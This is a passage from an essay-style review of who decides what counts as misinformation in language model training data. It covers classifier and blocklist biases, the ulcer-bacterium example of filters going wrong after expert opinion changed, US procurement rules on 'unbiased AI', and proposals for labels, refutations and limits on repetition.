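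The prediction about the order of myth and correction is the least likely to apply to language models. A person who reads a myth and then its correction can change their mind about the myth, but a model trained on the same text learns to produce the myth before any warning has appeared. A small experiment could test this by finetuning two models on the same refutations with the sentences in different orders.

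The evidence on inference is mixed because errors after a correction can have different causes. People who show continued influence return to the retracted claim, but Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models rarely chose the false capital, even when they played the card game badly. A clearer test would check whether a corrected model's mistakes follow from the myth. For example, researchers could ask the model to write a first-aid plan for someone who lives alone and see whether it includes coughing.

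Research on debunking in people applies directly when people read a model's corrections. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English and German speakers read models' responses to false statements. Only explicit refutations reliably made their beliefs more accurate. After an indirect objection, about 29% of participants' ratings marked the false statements as inaccurate, compared with 44 to 47% after an explicit refutation. Models learn how to phrase corrections partly from the text they train on, so this result is a reason to include refutations that say plainly what is false, even if the model learns no more facts from them than from gentler ones.

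## Who decides what counts as misinformation?

Every remedy for false text needs someone to decide which documents are false. That is easy for the coughing myth, because doctors agree on it, but much harder for claims that experts dispute or later change their minds about. In practice, much of the decision falls to people who never set out to judge truth, such as whoever compiled a list of rude words or the Reddit users who voted for a link. Governments and at least one developer have recently claimed a larger role in deciding.

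### Where the judgement enters

A developer who uses a quality classifier hands part of the decision to the people who wrote the reference texts. For GPT-3, those texts were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out how narrow the Reddit selection is. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 43% called themselves liberal and 19% called themselves conservative. In an open copy of the Reddit collection, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post.

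When a developer filters data with a list of blocked words or sites, whoever compiled the list decides what is removed, and they may have compiled it for another purpose. The C4 corpus, for example, was filtered with a list of words that a search engine's developers had wanted to keep out of its autocomplete suggestions. With source ratings, an outside organisation judges an outlet's record, and the developer applies that judgment to every page the outlet publishes.

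Human annotators bring their own views to their labels. Gururangan and colleagues cite a finding that ratings from Perspective API, the toxicity scorer used in several of the filtering experiments, align with those of white, conservative women. These annotators are more inclined than others to rate African American dialects as toxic.

When a language model scores the pages, as Llama did for FineWeb-Edu, the scores depend on the developer's instructions and on what the model learned from its own training text. That text includes pages from the same web that contains the misconceptions, so those misconceptions can affect which pages the model flags.

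### Whose writing gets through

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could match each one to data on its school and neighbourhood. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

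Each of these effects was small. Where local homes were worth twice as much, a school newspaper's average score was one percentage point higher. Newspapers in entirely rural counties scored about seven points lower than those in entirely urban ones. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

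The team also used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from outlets that a ratings site rated factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in the scores. With so many articles, they would probably have detected a large difference. This doesn't prove that the filter passes false articles as easily as true ones, since unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, such as football results. But a developer can't count on such a filter to remove misinformation, and it still puts some groups of writers at a disadvantage.

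The blocklist had a clearer effect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made with every filter except the list of banned words. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were therefore about three times as long on average as those kept, probably because a longer text has more chances to contain a banned word.

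Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into groups by their vocabulary. Groups that were mostly sexual made up only 31% of the sample. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Because "sex" is on the list, the filter would remove both pages claiming that a woman can't get pregnant the first time she has sex and pages explaining that she can.

Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets. By that estimate, the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus. Its share before the blocklist, calculated from these figures, was about 0.11%, so the dialect was already scarce and the blocklist made it scarcer. The researchers advise developers not to use blocklists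 on web text.

Neither of these filters targeted false claims. A misinformation filter could repeat their mistakes if the people who trained it treated informal English as a sign of unreliability. It would then keep a myth in a newspaper's health column and remove the correction that a nurse posted in dialect.

### Settled errors, disputes and reversals

The choice of judge matters more for some claims than for others. Any competent judge would agree that 0.35 is smaller than 0.4, because anyone can check it with a ruler. But economists disagree about how much raising the minimum wage affects employment, and the effect varies with the place and the size of the increase. Filtering out one side's papers would mean taking a side in that dispute.

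Some statements become false because the world changes. A page from 2015 that lists Britain as a member of the European Union was correct at the time. Dodge and colleagues checked when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, first recorded a sample of C4's pages. They estimate that 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, but a noticeable number were 10 to 20 years old. A checker that compared old pages with today's facts would flag many that were correct when written. Adding the date to each page would let a model learn the difference between past and present facts without anyone judging whether the page is true.

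The hardest cases are claims that experts rejected and later accepted. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, often caused by stress. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of most of their ulcer patients. They published the finding in The Lancet in 1984, but many specialists doubted that bacteria could cause ulcers in such an acidic place. Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacterium, developed stomach inflammation and reported the result in 1985. In 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

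Suppose a developer trained a language model in 1985 on 1,000 documents about ulcers, of which 970 blame acid and stress and 30 blame a bacterium. The developer has a classifier that follows the medical consensus of the day, and it flags 27 of those 30 as misinformation. For simplicity, it flags none of the other 970.

| Treatment in 1985 | Documents arguing for the bacterium | Documents blaming acid and stress | What a later correction requires |
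|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | 30 | 970 | Nothing for the 30 |
| Remove | 3 | 970 | Finding the 27 deleted documents again |
| Label | 30, of which 27 carry the label "false" | 970 | Changing 27 labels |
| Rewrite | 3 | 997 | Recovering the 27 originals |
| Add a refutation of each flagged document | 30 | 997 | Withdrawing or revising 27 refutations |

The 1985 model would have given acid and stress as the cause of ulcers whichever treatment the developer chose. But a doctor who asked about bacteria could have learned of the evidence from a model trained on the unchanged corpus, and perhaps from one trained with labels or refutations. Rewriting does the most damage because it turns 27 reports of new evidence into support for the old theory.

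Now suppose the developer trains a new model in 1995, after another 500 documents in favor of the bacterium have appeared. If the developer had kept everything, 530 of the 1,500 documents, or 35%, would support the bacterial account. Deleting 27 of them in 1985 lowers that share only to 34%. But if the developer runs the same classifier again, only 53 of the 530 remain, and the share falls to about 5%. Failing to update the filter therefore does far more harm here than the original deletion.

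Even an unfiltered corpus from 1995 favors the outdated theory, because it includes all the text written when that theory was the consensus. Refusing to filter would protect the dissenters' papers in 1985, but a model trained on the later corpus would still give patients the wrong answer.

### Who claims the authority now

President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

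Deciding which information is "reliable" takes the same kind of judgement that the order is meant to settle. The order also names one ideology. It says models must not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents such ideologies as a threat to accuracy.

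The budget director's instructions to agencies are milder. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask what the developer did during pretraining or post-training that affects factual accuracy, which would cover filtering, labelling and rewriting. And they may ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The memo doesn't require agencies to publish the answers, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

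These rules leave vendors a lot of freedom. The order, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, calls for guidance that avoids "over-prescription" and lets vendors comply in different ways. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A stricter system would address that criticism, but it would also give officials more power to decide what is true.

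By October 2026, two parts of the government had implemented the order differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" after companies and civil liberties groups objected. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. It also requires contractors to disclose changes they made to a model for a foreign government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

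The Pentagon issued its own guidance a day later and kept both principles. Its acquisition staff must apply them but can adapt the contract language to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond when the department notifies them of an answer that seems to break the rules.

Critics of the GSA clause focus on its undefined terms. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries that officials could declare some content "ideological" and refuse to work with a company on that basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the shorter clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts did. None of these American rules specifies what a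 developer should remove from a corpus, but a company that fears losing a contract may change its training data to avoid disputed answers.

China regulates training data directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer it to the public to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The measures also require the output to uphold "core socialist values", so the state decides what happens when truthfulness and those values conflict. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This helps outsiders see where the text came from, but the Act doesn't set a standard for which of it is true.

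Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has proposed letting a model decide. In a post on 20 June 2025, he said that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He also asked users to submit "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true (Business Today, 2025).

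Maini and colleagues showed that a developer can rewrite text at scale, but the model doing the rewriting tends to keep any misconception it has learned as fact. Choosing "divisive facts" would also introduce the views of Musk and his followers.

An earlier episode shows how easily a developer can bias such judgements. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions in February 2025 so that it ignored sources describing Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised. Users can sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions, but they would find it much harder to detect a similar bias in a rewritten corpus.

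Outsiders can check a developer's judgement only if the developer discloses it. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, so Gururangan and colleagues had to build a copy of the filter. Open projects disclose more. The FineWeb-Edu team published the instructions they gave to Llama, so anyone can see that accuracy was not among the criteria. Dodge and colleagues released three versions of the C4 data with different amounts of filtering, which let other researchers examine what the blocklist removed.

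### Experts, raters, several camps or no judge

Following expert consensus is the obvious policy for medicine and science. A developer has no better way to assess thousands of medical claims, and for every rejected idea that proves right, as Barry Marshall's claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers did, there are many quack cures that stay wrong. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, recommend giving authoritative sources extra weight on sensitive topics. They also suggest removing or down-weighting medical pages that rely heavily on rarely cited journals.

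Rules based on prestige can exclude new evidence, which doesn't always appear in the most prominent places. The Lancet published Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper, but Marshall's experiment on himself appeared in the less prominent Medical Journal of Australia. Consensus also helps little when a question mixes facts with values or when experts disagree.

Source ratings take less work, since one rating covers thousands of pages, and local raters may know things that a developer doesn't. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest checking text about sub-Saharan Africa against the work of Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, and paying such groups for their help. Ratings suit outlets that routinely publish fabrications, but they are much weaker against misconceptions, which reliable outlets also repeat. They also depend on public trust in the rater, and Gururangan and colleagues note that readers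 are more likely to consider news factual when its politics match their own.

A third approach is to use more than one standard. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because the right text depends on what the model is for. They recommend including writers and genres that current filters leave out. For a contested claim, a developer could keep the best texts from each camp and record who holds which view. Doing the same for a settled error would make it look like a respectable opinion. Someone therefore still has to decide which disputes are real, but that is a narrower decision than choosing the winner of each one.

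The case for minimal filtering is that nobody deserves the power to decide what counts as misinformation, and that no one can learn from a deleted document. It has some technical support, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models do better when trained on unfiltered text, given enough training. But an unfiltered corpus favors whoever publishes the most. Ferentinos and colleagues report that content attacking medical science far outperforms content defending it on social media. They also describe "data voids", obscure topics with so little written about them that a propagandist can easily become the leading source.

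Limiting repetition could reduce this advantage without anyone having to judge what is true. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest including information about a common scam with context but excluding its many repetitions. A developer could apply the same limit to every text, true or false. Suppose the 70 documents repeating the coughing myth are copies of 7 chain messages, while the 30 that deny it are all different. Keeping one copy of each text would leave 7 documents that repeat the myth and 30 that deny it, so the myth's share would fall from 70% to 19%. The limit wouldn't help with a misconception that thousands of people express in their own words, and it would also remove copies of a public health warning that many sites repeat.

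### What labels and refutations change

Anyone who labels or refutes a claim must first decide that it is false, as they would before deleting it, and can be wrong for the same reasons. But with a label or refutation, the disputed text stays in the corpus next to the verdict, where another person can examine both. A refutation gives that person more to examine than a label does, because it includes reasons. For example, a gastroenterologist reading a 1985 refutation of the claim that bacteria cause ulcers could have objected to the argument that bacteria can't survive in stomach acid.

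Deletion can be open to inspection too, if the developer keeps the removed documents and records why each was removed. Dodge and colleagues argue that anyone who documents a corpus should analyse both what the filters excluded and what they kept. A useful record for a misinformation filter would list the claims the filter targets, who judged them and when, and how often the filter removed sound documents in each dialect and subject. A developer who can't legally publish the documents could still publish those figures.

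Changing a label doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The developer has to train a new model or try to correct the old one, and Tian and Rizoiu found that correction may not repair the model's decisions. Disclaimers mostly failed to stop finetuned models from treating false claims as true, which makes them less useful against misinformation but also limits the damage when a true claim is wrongly labeled false.

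A label's wording affects whether it stays accurate when expert opinion changes. If a 1985 paper linking ulcers to bacteria had been labeled "False", someone would have had to find and correct the mistake. "Most specialists rejected this in 1985" would still be true today. Writing that kind of label also requires less knowledge, because the labeler has to know what specialists think but not whether they are right.
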